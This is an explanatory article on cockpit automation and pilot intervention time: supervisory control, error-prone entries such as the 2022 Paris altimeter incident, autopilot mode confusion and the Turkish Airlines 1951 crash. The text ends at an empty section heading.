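# Cockpit automation and the time pilots have to intervene in rare events

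## From moving the controls to managing intent

Cockpit automation is the equipment that controls, navigates and monitors an aircraft on its pilots' instructions. Xu (2022), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, lists the main parts on a large airliner, including the flight management system (FMS), a computer that stores the route and works out the path to follow; the autopilot, which steers the aircraft; the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust; and displays that show what each is doing. In normal conditions, according to Xu, this equipment can fly every part of a trip except the takeoff. Pilots therefore spend most of a flight managing intent, which means giving the automation goals, such as a route, altitude or speed, and checking that the aircraft meets them. They also remain responsible for rare events that the equipment cannot handle, when they may have several minutes to respond or only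 a few seconds.

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) recounts that Hiram Maxim patented a device for stabilising aircraft in 1891, twelve years before the first powered flight. By the 1930s, aviators considered autopilots essential for long distances. The larger change came in the 1980s, when manufacturers put digital computers between the pilot and the flight path. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) describes this as a move from controlling the aircraft's trajectory to managing the systems that control it. Engineers had added the equipment piece by piece and did not realise at the time that they were changing the pilot's job.

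### The layers of control

Each piece of this automation works as a feedback loop that measures some quantity, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. The loops are nested, and the outer ones work more slowly and set the targets for the inner ones. Boy uses Captain Etienne Tarnowski's scheme of four loops and gives each a time constant, which is roughly how long the loop takes to respond to a change.

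| Loop | Time constant | What the automation takes over | What the pilot still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | about 0.5 seconds | Holding one quantity at a time, such as heading or speed | Sets the value and watches that the aircraft holds it |
| Guidance | about 15 seconds | Controlling several quantities together | Chooses autopilot modes and their targets |
| Navigation | about 1 minute | Following a stored route | Enters the route, checks it and changes it |
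| Air traffic management | about 10 minutes | Coordinating aircraft and ground systems | Negotiates and accepts changes to the plan |

To climb to 10,000 feet by hand, a pilot raises the nose, adds thrust, watches the speed and starts to level off shortly before reaching the altitude. With the autopilot on, the pilot dials 10,000 into a panel above the main instruments and selects a climb mode. If the altitude is already part of the route in the FMS, the pilot may have typed it in before departure, and the task during the climb is to check that the aircraft levels off where it should.

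Pilots cannot do some control tasks themselves. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA study that also describes nested loops, give the example of the yaw damper, which suppresses a side-to-side oscillation that is usually too quick for a human to control because people respond with a delay. Sheridan, Bürki-Cohen and Corker, in *Human Transient Into-the-Loop Simulation for NGATS*, modelled an aircraft whose controller acted late or only at intervals. As the delay grew relative to the aircraft's own lag, corrections arrived out of step with the motion and the aircraft began to oscillate around its target. When the interval between corrections was long enough, the oscillations grew without limit. A person who needs several seconds to respond can therefore manage a route but not a half-second control loop.

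Crews only occasionally make choices at the level above the route, such as where to divert when the destination closes. Wiener and Curry list factors the captain must weigh in that case, including weather, runway length, terrain, fuel cost and maintenance facilities. They predicted that equipment would work out alternatives and the pilot would still decide. Decision aids belong at this level. They are software that now does some of the work of finding alternatives, increasingly with AI. A crew may consult one for an hour-long problem or for an engine failure, so decision aids do not form a fifth loop with its own time constant.

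The pilot's involvement can also vary within a layer. Billings distinguishes three arrangements. Under management by delegation, the pilot gives the automation a specific task, such as holding a heading. Under management by consent, the automation works towards a goal but needs the pilot's approval before each new phase. The Airbus A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruise until the pilot acts. Under management by exception, the automation carries out the whole programme unless the pilot objects. Because this last arrangement requires the least action from the pilot, it also gives the pilot the fewest occasions to notice that the programme is wrong.

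### Two pilots, and the phases with least time

Airlines removed people from the cockpit as they added equipment. Boy counts five technical crew members on transoceanic flights until the 1950s, when airlines dropped the radio specialist. They dropped the navigator in the 1970s, after inertial navigation arrived, and the flight engineer in the 1980s. Of the two pilots who remain, the pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the automation. The pilot monitoring checks that path, the autopilot's modes and the other pilot, and speaks up when something departs from the plan.

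Monitoring by the second pilot matters most near the ground. An airliner descending on the usual three-degree path at 140 knots loses about 740 feet a minute, so at 500 feet it is about 40 seconds from the runway. Wiener and Curry describe an approach in which the aircraft crossed the runway threshold at 184 knots, 61 knots above the reference speed. The ground proximity warning had sounded three times, but the captain continued, landed about halfway down the runway and ran off the end. US accident investigators attributed the accident to the captain's lack of awareness of the aircraft's speed and performance, and named the copilot's failure to call out the deviations as a contributing factor.

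Takeoff can leave even less time. In another of their cases, a DC-9 at Denver had reached about 150 knots and was raising its nose when the stall warning went off falsely. Airspeed and attitude were normal, and both pilots had experienced false warnings on takeoff before. But they had a split second to choose between stopping, which would almost certainly cause an overrun, and taking off in an aircraft that might not fly. They stopped, and the aircraft overran the runway. A go-around, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away, leaves little time because the pilots have so much to do. They have to reverse a descent, add thrust, retract flaps and landing gear and give the automation new goals, all close to the ground and often unexpectedly.

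### Supervisory control and its early critics

Researchers usually call the pilot's role in an automated cockpit supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, distinguishes three roles. People are "in the loop" when they control a machine directly and "out of the loop" when they have no control or no feedback. A supervisor is "on the loop", which means the machine does the work and the person must be ready to intervene.

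Wiener and Curry doubted that more automation would always make flying safer. By 1980 engineers could automate most cockpit functions, and Wiener and Curry thought the useful question was now whether they should. They suggested that cockpit automation might already have gone too far. They mainly disputed the belief that automation removes human error, because in their cases it often moved the error somewhere else. One crew entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one while setting up the navigation system, and neither the crew nor the equipment detected the mistake until after takeoff. They also objected to autopilots that fail "gracefully", disconnecting so gently that the crew may not notice until the aircraft is far from where it should be.

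Accident rates did not support the strongest version of this warning. After ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners, Billings found that US rates had stayed level or fallen. Wiener and Curry themselves credited the ground proximity warning with a dramatic drop in collisions with terrain. The evidence better supported their narrower point, since Billings also found a new class of accidents arising from the interaction between crews and automation.

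*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known statement of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants and drew some examples from aviation. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator's job is then to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skill fades without use, and knowledge of the process is hard to recall when it is rarely needed. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than ordinary operation, from someone who has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, those that seldom need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

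The argument rests on mechanisms and scattered studies, not on a measured rate of failed takeovers. Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem remains. Boy writes that "everything went right" once the industry understood that the pilot's job had changed. Barshi, who works at NASA and holds airline pilot qualifications, finds that crews still struggle to switch from supervising to controlling in time. Xu cites a 2017 review by Strauch, which concluded that the ironies of automation remained unresolved after more than thirty years, and points to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which are hard to reconcile with Boy's view.

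### The time budget

Whether a takeover succeeds depends on two quantities. The time available runs from the start of a deviation to the harm itself, such as a stall or a collision with the ground. The time needed is the sum of everything that has to happen first:

margin = time available − (notice + diagnose + decide + act + aircraft response)

The intervention window is shorter than the time available because the aircraft needs time to respond. It closes at the last moment when a pilot's action can still prevent harm. If an aircraft would hit the ground in 20 seconds and needs 5 seconds to pull out of its descent, the window is 15 seconds, and the crew has to notice, diagnose, decide and act within it. If they need longer than that, the margin is negative and the intervention comes too late.

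Delay can build up in any of these terms. Wiener and Curry reprint short reports of such delays from a cockpit newsletter. In one, an autopilot levelled the aircraft with the throttles at idle, and the speed fell close to the stall before anyone noticed. In another, an aircraft turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew saw this immediately, yet the aircraft turned more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted, which takes about 15 seconds at the standard rate of turn. In a third, a bend in the radio glide path at 500 feet made the autopilot pitch the nose down sharply. The pilot was fully aware of it but did not react until the aircraft needed a very low pull-up. The reports are too brief to show why these pilots were slow to act, but better warnings would have helped little in the last two cases.

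Anyone who has only been watching also needs time to diagnose the problem. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A supervisor who has to act at once has no such period and works from minimum information. The stages do not always follow in order, however. A well-practised response can stabilise the aircraft before the pilot understands the fault, and Bainbridge recommends such responses as a way to "buy time".

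The human terms in the time budget also vary. Sheridan and colleagues report that the time people take to respond correctly tends to follow a lognormal distribution, in which most responses cluster at the quick end and a few take very long. They show that this distribution closely fits the times three-person teams needed to recover from a sudden loss of coolant in a nuclear plant simulator. Suppose, for illustration, that the median response takes 5 seconds and the natural logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.7. Then one response in twenty takes longer than about 16 seconds, and one in a hundred longer than about 25. A 10-second window would give the typical crew twice the time it needs, but about one crew in six would miss it.

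### Two ways to lose the margin

People who say that automation narrows the window may mean either of two things. One is that automation shortens the time available, which it does when a fault in the automatic equipment starts a deviation that is fast or close to the ground. Wiener and Curry describe a Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, that had an automatic device intended to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine. Shortly after the aircraft took off from Los Angeles, a broken hose in a sensor caused the device to feather the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that it gave no thrust, although the right engine had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

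Automation can also leave the total time available unchanged but delay the moment when anyone notices a problem. A Pan American Boeing 707 was cruising at 36,000 feet when its autopilot disengaged gently. The aircraft entered a steep descending spiral before the crew acted, and it lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. They survived because they had enough altitude, but the same delay on approach would have been fatal.

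Automation can also give the crew more time by holding the aircraft steady while they work on a problem. Bainbridge cites a simulator study by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results on a single simple task, but the autopilot did better in the complex setting of a cockpit. Bainbridge also cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned further ahead with the autopilot on, probably because it freed them to think.

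An autopilot that holds the aircraft steady may also hide a fault. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting against it until the trend is beyond control. In a hypothetical case, a fault would bring a hand-flown aircraft to the edge of a stall in 60 seconds. The pilot would feel it through the controls after 5 seconds and have 55 left to respond. An autopilot that counters the fault might stretch the 60 seconds to 180. But if the crew notices only when the autopilot reaches its limit, at 170 seconds, they have 10 seconds to respond, even though the total time has tripled.

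Earlier and clearer information about what the automation is doing helps a crew that would otherwise notice a problem late, but it does little when the crew has only a few seconds to intervene. Bainbridge held that failures that fast require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

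## Telling the aircraft what to do

Pilots give an airliner most of its instructions before it leaves the gate, then revise them in flight, when they usually have less time to check them. They enter instructions into the flight management system (FMS) using a keypad and screen near each pilot, or directly into the autopilot using the panel above the main instruments.

### Loading the flight

One pilot first loads the route from the airline's flight plan, or types it in, and adds the runway and departure procedure from a stored navigation database. Both pilots then compare the waypoints, tracks and distances on the screen with the flight plan, and step through the route on the map display. A wrong waypoint often appears there as a sharp turn or a leg of implausible length.

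The crew then enters the weight of the loaded aircraft without fuel, and the FMS adds the fuel and uses the total to calculate speeds. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the speed an aircraft needs grows with the square root of its weight. If the crew of a 63-tonne A320 entered 53 tonnes, the FMS would calculate an approach speed of about 127 knots instead of 139. The two pilots often calculate takeoff speeds independently on tablets and compare the results before entering them. This catches a slip by one pilot, but not a wrong weight that both pilots use.

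Published departures and arrivals also contain speed and altitude constraints, such as crossing a waypoint at or above 5,000 feet. The FMS loads these with the procedure. The crew checks them against the chart and adds any that a controller imposes.

Before descending, the crew goes through similar steps for the approach. BEA's *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), a report by the French civil aviation safety investigators on a near-collision with the ground at Paris, describes the routine on an A320. The pilot flying fills in the approach page of the FMS and the pilot monitoring checks it. In the Paris case, both pilots also noted the recorded airport weather, compared notes and calculated the landing performance.

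Crews have to wait until the descent to change the altimeter setting. An altimeter measures the pressure of the outside air and converts its difference from a reference pressure into an altitude. At high altitude all crews use the same reference, 1013 hectopascals (hPa), which helps keep aircraft apart. Lower down they change to the QNH, the local pressure corrected to sea level. On the A320 they set it by hand on three instruments. US crews make this change at about 18,000 feet, well before the approach. At Paris on the day of the incident, the change came at about 7,000 feet, when the pilots were also dealing with storms and a busy radio frequency. Airbus' *Altimeter Setting* links wrong settings to high workload, interruptions, changes in the usual division of tasks and missing cross-checks.

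### Choosing a level of automation

With the data loaded, the crew can let the FMS guide the aircraft, select targets directly on the panel, or fly by hand. Under FMS guidance, the autopilot follows the stored turns and altitude constraints. If the pilot dials 3,000 feet and selects a simple descent, the autopilot generally descends to that altitude without applying the constraints in the route. This makes the aircraft's behavior easier to predict than under FMS guidance, but the pilots have to remember the constraints themselves.

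A crew should step down to a simpler level of automation when it cannot enter and check a change in the time available. Suppose a controller assigns a new runway while the aircraft is flying at 240 knots, and the crew needs 90 seconds to program and verify the new approach. The aircraft covers six nautical miles in that time. Dialling the assigned heading and altitude takes a few seconds, and the crew can return to the FMS once the aircraft is going the right way. Stepping down also makes sense when the aircraft does something neither pilot can explain, because they can correct the flight path first and then look for the faulty entry.

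For *Safe work practice*, Wahl, Evjemo and Lind (2023) interviewed five captains and ten first officers from four airlines about how they choose a level of automation. The pilots changed the level during a flight according to the weather, the route's complexity and the crew's capacity. One first officer recalled a short winter flight in bad weather on which the crew engaged the autopilot as soon as they could after departure, so they could plan and divide the work. Other pilots relied on the autopilot at unfamiliar airports, at night, or where traffic and restricted airspace required accurate navigation.

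Flying by hand moves tasks to the pilot monitoring, who also has to watch more closely. One captain was not keen on that after a 14- or 15-hour day. Some of the less experienced pilots were reluctant to disconnect the autopilot because they did not want to inconvenience a colleague.

The same pilots also gave reasons for using less automation: programming can take longer than the manoeuvre itself, for example when birds appear on the approach, and regular hand flying preserves skill and confidence. Experienced pilots had seen younger colleagues keep programming when they should have taken control. One described a go-around in good weather in which the first officer struggled to level off at 3,000 feet and tried and failed to engage the autopilot.

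Wahl and colleagues relied on 15 pilots' own accounts and did not measure whether the pilots' choices made flights safer. The interviews suggest that a pilot's choice depends partly on workload, on what the other pilot seems to expect, and on how familiar the route is. One captain admitted to double-checking less on a familiar route than on the way to a new destination, when the captain checked every entry systematically.

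### Errors that look normal

One pilot told Wahl and colleagues that the autopilot is "the dumbest pilot in the airline" because it only does what it is told. If a pilot makes an entry error, the target itself changes. The autopilot then follows the wrong plan accurately, and the indications that pilots normally use to judge whether a flight is going well all look right. When a pilot handles the aircraft badly, by contrast, the instruments show how far it is from its target, such as a speed ten knots too high or a drifting altitude.

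On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending at night towards Cali, Colombia, when its crew accepted a more direct approach than the one they had prepared. In the rush, one of them entered "R" in the FMS for a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart identified by that letter. The database held Rozo under its full name, and the first "R" on the list was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The pilots did not verify the selection, and the autopilot turned the aircraft towards Romeo while it continued to descend. By the time they noticed and turned back, there were mountains between them and the airport. The aircraft hit a ridge, and 159 of the 163 people on board died. Selecting a heading directly would have let the crew stay in the valley while they sorted out the route.

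Pilots can also make entry errors when they select targets directly. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night. One knob on its autopilot panel set either a descent angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. The crew probably intended an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at approach speed. In the other mode, the digits "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a mountain about a minute after starting its final descent, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators considered this confusion a probable explanation but could not establish it with certainty. Airbus later changed the panel to display vertical speed in four digits.

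Both crews could have found evidence of the mistake on their instruments. At Cali the aircraft was turning away from the airport, and at Strasbourg it was descending about four times too fast. A wrong altimeter setting can give the crew much less evidence.

### Paris, May 2022

On 23 May 2022, an A320 from Stockholm with 178 people on board was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle in cloud and heavy rain. The runway's instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft down a radio beam, was out of service, so the crew used an approach with lateral guidance from satellites and vertical guidance from the barometric altimeter.

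The recorded airport weather gave the QNH as 1001 hPa. According to BEA, a controller mistakenly gave the crew 1011, which the co-pilot repeated and the captain set. Two minutes later, the controller gave them the same wrong figure. She afterwards suggested that she might have confused the setting with the flight's call sign, which ended in 4311.

Each hectopascal of error shifts the displayed altitude by 28 feet, as Airbus' *Use the Correct BARO Setting for Approach* explains:

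displayed altitude = true altitude + 28 × (pressure set − actual pressure)

The altimeter setting was 10 hPa too high, so the display read about 280 feet higher than the aircraft's actual altitude. The FMS used the same reading to work out whether the aircraft was on its descent path, so it showed no deviation. The aircraft flew parallel to the published path, about 280 feet below it.

The cost in time follows from the rate of descent. At 140 knots an aircraft covers about 236 feet a second, and on a 3-degree path:

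rate of descent = 236 × tan 3° ≈ 12.4 feet per second

time lost = 280 ÷ 12.4 ≈ 23 seconds

Over level terrain, the aircraft would reach the ground about 23 seconds early and roughly 0.9 nautical miles short of the intended touchdown point. The recorded flight data are close to these figures. When the crew believed they were passing 1,000 feet above the airport, the aircraft was flying at 139 knots and descending at 738 feet a minute, or 12.3 feet a second. Apart from its height, it met the requirements for a stable approach.

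The crew had to go around at their decision altitude unless they could see the runway. They were 122 feet above the ground when they reached it, instead of about 400, which left roughly ten seconds before impact. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled up six seconds later, at 52 feet. The aircraft sank to 6 feet before it climbed away. It had been descending at 12 feet a second, so it would probably have hit the ground if the captain had begun the same manoeuvre half a second later.

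The airline had set the decision altitude 50 feet above the published minimum so that its aircraft would not sink below that minimum during a go-around. Without the extra 50 feet, and with the same six-second delay, the captain would have pulled up about four seconds later, when the aircraft was almost on the ground. Neither pilot knew how close they had come to the ground. The captain learned of the low-altitude alert two days later.

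### Which barriers failed

Several checks and warnings should have stood between the controller's slip and the ground.

| Barrier | What happened on the first approach |
|---|---|
| Repeating the setting to the controller | The co-pilot accurately repeated the wrong figure, and the controller did not notice her own mistake |
| Comparing the altimeters | They agreed, because they had the same wrong setting |
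| Checking altitude against distance every nautical mile | The figures matched the chart, because the displayed altitude and the descent path contained the same error |
| Terrain warning on the aircraft | It gave no alert, because the aircraft was in a zone near the runway where the old software suppressed alerts |
| Low-altitude alarm in the tower | It went off at 239 feet. The controller called nine seconds later, and the pilots said they did not hear him |
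| Automatic height callouts | The equipment produced them in later tests, but the pilots recalled only those at 2,500 and 1,000 feet |
| Approach lights | The controller had forgotten to switch them on |
| Decision altitude | The crew could not see the runway and went around |

A cross-check can expose a wrong entry only if it uses information from another source. The altimeter comparison and the distance checks did not, and each successful check made the crew more confident in the wrong path. With no view outside, they had one independent indication of height, the radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground with radio waves. BEA was not surprised that they did not use it to find the error. The crew's procedures did not require using the radio altimeter this way, which takes effort at a busy moment and works only where the ground before the runway is fairly flat.

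Comparing the controller's figure with the weather notes would have been easier. The co-pilot usually did this but said he had no time on this occasion, and neither Airbus nor the airline required it. A study by the French weather service, which BEA cites, found that the QNH changes by no more than 1 hPa over 30 minutes in 99.77 percent of cases. A sudden difference of 10 hPa would therefore have been a strong sign of a mistake.

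The alarm in the tower came too late to offer much protection. It was designed to allow 21 seconds, three for the controller to speak and 18 for the crew and aircraft to respond. The aircraft was at 239 feet and descending at 12 feet a second, which put it about 20 seconds from the ground. A prompt and urgent call might still have helped, but the controller asked whether the crew were okay and could see the runway, and did not mention the QNH.

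Simulations for the investigation showed that a newer terrain warning, which uses satellite position, would have sounded about 15 seconds before the aircraft's lowest point. They also showed that an altimeter-setting monitor, which compares barometric altitude with other data such as GPS altitude, would have sounded 2 minutes and 22 seconds before that point. When BEA published its report, few airliners had such a monitor, and about 1,600 aircraft still had terrain-warning equipment that would have given no alert in the same circumstances.

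The crew flew the second approach with the same wrong setting. During the go-around a controller had given them the correct QNH, but the co-pilot read back 1011 again and the controller missed the error. When the tower reported another terrain alert, the co-pilot replied that they were well established on the path. This time the approach lights were on and the pilots saw the runway from more than 600 feet up, so the captain could correct the path by eye.

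At the end of 2022, Airbus changed its procedures to require crews to compare the controller's QNH with the one they used to prepare the approach. A year later it also asked them to set the expected value in advance, on the standby instrument if the main ones do not allow it. *Incorrect Barometric Altimeter Setting* (2025), a bulletin that the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) revised after further incidents, recommends similar checks. It also recommends that air traffic services identify errors using the altimeter settings that many aircraft already transmit.

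Earlier cases suggest that procedures alone will not be enough. In 2021 a crew approaching Nantes flew about 530 feet too low after reading back the QNH incorrectly, although their airline already required them to confirm it with another source. Setting a value in advance can also cause errors. BEA describes a Boeing 787 that approached Abu Dhabi in 2020 about 280 feet too low because its altimeters still had a preset value from its departure from Beijing. Crews can also compare barometric altitude with GPS altitude. *Crosscheck your QNH Setting*, by the regional aircraft manufacturer ATR, warns that the two can differ even when the setting is correct, but a discrepancy can still prompt the crew to ask the controller.

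Nobody knows how often crews fly with the wrong altimeter setting (QNH). The French authorities found 146 reports of this error on approach between 2020 and 2022. In 41 percent of them the crew had repeated the correct QNH and then entered a different one, and in 38 percent nobody noticed the error during the flight. Only one French airline was systematically searching its flight data for such errors, so the reports probably miss many cases.

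Of the reports, 58 percent concerned ILS approaches, where a wrong altimeter setting does not move the final descent path. BEA concluded that the widespread use of ILS had probably hidden the danger for decades. At the time of its report, European rules required air traffic services to limit ILS to low-visibility approaches by June 2030. Satellite approaches can also provide a vertical path that does not depend on the altimeter, but at the end of 2022 fewer than 500 of more than 10,000 Airbus aircraft had the equipment for this.

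## Reading what the automation is doing

A target altitude on the autopilot panel sets where the aircraft should level off, but the crew also need to know how it will get there. It can climb at a constant speed and let the rate of climb vary, or climb at a constant rate and let the speed vary. This depends on the mode, which is the state of the autopilot or autothrottle that determines which quantity it controls and to what target. Pilots read the modes on the mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main flight display. On a Boeing 737-800, the left part of the strip shows the autothrottle's mode, and the centre and right parts show how the autopilot is controlling the horizontal and vertical path, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010).

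### How modes change

An active mode is controlling the aircraft, while an armed mode takes over once a certain condition is met. When a crew arms the approach mode, for example, the autopilot keeps flying the assigned heading until it receives the radio beam that leads to the runway, then turns to follow the beam without further instruction.

Some mode changes therefore happen when a pilot presses a button, and others happen minutes after the pilot set them up. The automation can also revert, or fall back to another mode when it can no longer sustain the current one. If an A320 pilot turns the altitude knob to select a new altitude while the autopilot is levelling off, the autopilot abandons the level-off and reverts to holding its current vertical speed. The pilot may not realise that this has changed the mode.

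Modes are harder to follow because the autopilot and autothrottle share the work of controlling speed. The physics links the two:

thrust − drag = weight × (climb gradient + acceleration ÷ g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the climb gradient is negative in a descent. With the thrust fixed, an aircraft can climb more steeply only by accelerating less. In a climb, the autothrottle usually sets a fixed thrust and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. On an approach, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to stay on the descent path, so the autothrottle has to hold the speed. Both arrangements depend on one of the two controlling speed, but in the two accidents described below neither was, and the mode annunciator indicated this with only one word.

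### Two state machines

Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* describes mode confusion precisely. It treats the autopilot as a state machine, a list of states with rules for how each event leads from one state to the next. The pilot has a second state machine in mind, learned from manuals and experience, and uses it to predict what the autopilot will do.

A pilot's mental model of the automation is always simpler than the automation itself, and that is often harmless. If two sequences of steps both end in a state the pilot wants, the pilot does not need to know which one the automation followed. The model becomes inadequate when it leaves out a condition that changes the result. An event then puts the automation in one state while the pilot believes it is in another, and the pilot supervises the aircraft on that mistaken belief.

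Degani and Heymann found such a condition in the autopilot of a modern airliner. Suppose the aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet in vertical speed mode. At a height that depends on the rate of climb, here 7,000 feet, the autopilot switches by itself to capture mode and begins to level off gradually. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to descend, and the pilot dials in the new altitude. A pilot might reasonably assume that the aircraft always goes to the altitude in the window. The table compares that assumption with what the autopilot does.

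| State | Event | Real autopilot | Pilot's simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed, climbing | Aircraft reaches 7,000 feet | Changes to capture | Changes to capture |
| Capture, at 8,500 feet | Pilot leaves 9,000 feet set | Levels off at 9,000 feet | Levels off at 9,000 feet |
| Capture, at 8,500 feet | Pilot sets 8,000 feet | Descends and captures 8,000 feet | Descends and captures 8,000 feet |
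| Capture, at 8,500 feet | Pilot sets 6,000 feet | Keeps climbing, with no altitude at which to stop | Descends and captures 6,000 feet |

The two machines behave the same way in the first three rows and differently in the fourth. The hidden condition is whether the new altitude is above or below the altitude at which capture began. A pilot could fly for years and encounter only the cases in which the simple model works.

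In the fourth case, which the crew reported to NASA, the aircraft was climbing through 26,500 feet towards 27,000 when a controller told the pilots to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the autopilot had already entered capture mode, and the aircraft went on climbing at about 300 feet a minute. No altitude warning sounded. The pilots noticed the climb only at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude. At that rate, the 2,000-foot climb took nearly seven minutes. The pilots had plenty of time to intervene, but nothing prompted them to look sooner.

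Explaining the rule to pilots would not solve the problem, because they would also need to know the altitude at which capture began. The display does not show this altitude in advance or keep it afterwards, so a pilot would have to watch for the mode change and read the altitude at that moment. Degani and Heymann conclude that designers must change either the autopilot's behaviour or the display, ideally so that it shows directly whether the aircraft will capture the new altitude.

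Engineers can use computers to search for such mismatches before an aircraft flies. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review work that looks for potential mode confusion using formal verification, a way of proving mathematically whether a model of a system has a given property. The proof covers only the model, which must be small enough to analyse and include a realistic account of what pilots believe. It can show that a mismatch is possible, but finding out how often crews experience it requires observing pilots.

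### Automation surprise

Pilots usually discover a mismatch when the aircraft does something they did not expect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots at Ohio State University in the 1990s, helped establish the term "automation surprise" for this. They traced these surprises to a combination of automation that acts without an instruction just beforehand, gaps in the pilot's understanding of it, and weak feedback about what it is doing or will do next. In a simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots, published in 1994, they found that most difficulties came from poor awareness of the automation's modes and gaps in the pilots' understanding of how it fitted together.

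The word "surprise" can be misleading because pilots are surprised only once they notice a mismatch. The crew climbing past 27,000 feet wasn't surprised until the controller spoke. The time pilots have to intervene depends on how long the mismatch goes unnoticed, which depends on where they look.

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested this in a 2007 study. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator while equipment tracked their eyes. The researchers built difficult automation events into the flight, recorded how the pilots responded, and separately examined their understanding of the modes. The pilots watched basic quantities such as speed and altitude far more than the mode annunciator. They often failed to verify modes they had selected, and often missed changes the automation made on its own. Some looked at the annunciation but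 did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

The scenario concentrated troublesome events into an hour, so the study does not give a rate of lapses for ordinary flights. But the pilots were experienced on the aircraft type and the lapses were common, so carelessness by a few individuals probably doesn't explain them. Watching speed and altitude most is also sensible, since these show directly whether the aircraft is in danger. However, a pilot who does this learns of a wrong mode only after the speed or altitude has begun to go wrong.

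Eye movements are an imperfect measure of awareness. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* notes that a pilot can look at an indication without understanding it and can be aware of information without looking straight at it. The number of missed glances is therefore not an exact count of missed mode changes, so the 2007 study also used the pilots' actions and their knowledge of the modes.

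A second pilot should catch what the first one misses, but both will miss the same things if they look at the same things. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis examined 375 segments of manoeuvring before the final approach, flown by Boeing 737 crews. When the autopilot was on, the pilot flying spent an average of 48 seconds looking at the attitude indicator, which shows how far the nose is up or down, compared with 213 seconds in manual flight. The pilot monitoring also spent less time on that instrument, 40 seconds instead of 59, and both pilots spent more time on the navigation display.

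### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people on board. The first officer, who was new to the airline, was flying the aircraft under the captain's instruction, and a third pilot sat behind them as a safety observer.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The autothrottle took its height from the left one unless that altimeter marked its signal as faulty. During this flight, the left altimeter intermittently gave a reading of −8 feet and marked it as valid. The Dutch Safety Board never found out why.

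Just before touchdown, the 737's autothrottle normally enters a mode called retard flare, which closes the throttles so that the aircraft settles onto the runway. Several conditions must be met, including a radio height below 27 feet, flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees, and an autopilot that is neither holding an altitude nor changing to a selected one. The faulty altimeter was already showing a height below 27 feet when the crew, at 2,000 feet, selected a descent in vertical speed mode, which met the autopilot condition. The autothrottle then closed the throttles, as it was designed to do for landing. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was reading correctly, and continued to fly the approach.

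| Time | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 to 10:24:23 | 2,000 feet | about 168 knots as the descent begins | The crew select a descent. The annunciator changes to "RETARD" and thrust falls to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 feet | 169 knots | The aircraft meets the descent path from above |
| 10:25:10 | 900 feet | 158 knots | The crew select landing flaps |
| 10:25:23 | 750 feet | 144 knots | Speed falls through the selected value |
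| about 10:25:38 | about 570 feet | 126 knots | The frame around the speed figure turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 460 feet | 107 knots | The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, activates |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 feet | stalled | A pilot pushes the throttles fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | ground | | The recording ends as the aircraft hits a field |

Nine people died, including all three pilots. In the 24 seconds after its speed fell below the selected value, the aircraft lost 37 knots, or about 1.5 knots a second. That is a deceleration of 0.08 g, so by the equation above, thrust was too low by about 8 percent of the aircraft's weight. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the path, which could work only until the wings reached their maximum lift.

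The first cue to the wrong mode, the word "RETARD", appeared about a minute and a half before the stick shaker activated. The crew did not react to the falling speed until then, about 15 seconds before impact. They had less than 15 seconds to intervene. Simulator tests showed that they could have recovered by applying full thrust immediately, but once the aircraft had stalled, at between 400 and 450 feet, it needed 500 to 800 feet to recover.

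The crew reacted quickly enough. Within about a second, someone, probably the first officer, pushed the throttles halfway forward. The captain then called that he had control, and the first officer presumably let go. The autothrottle was still in retard mode, which returns the throttles to idle unless a pilot holds them, so it pulled them back. In the usual mode for that phase of flight, they stay where a pilot leaves them. The crew disconnected the autothrottle, but the throttles stayed at idle for about seven more seconds.

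### Why the cue did not stand out

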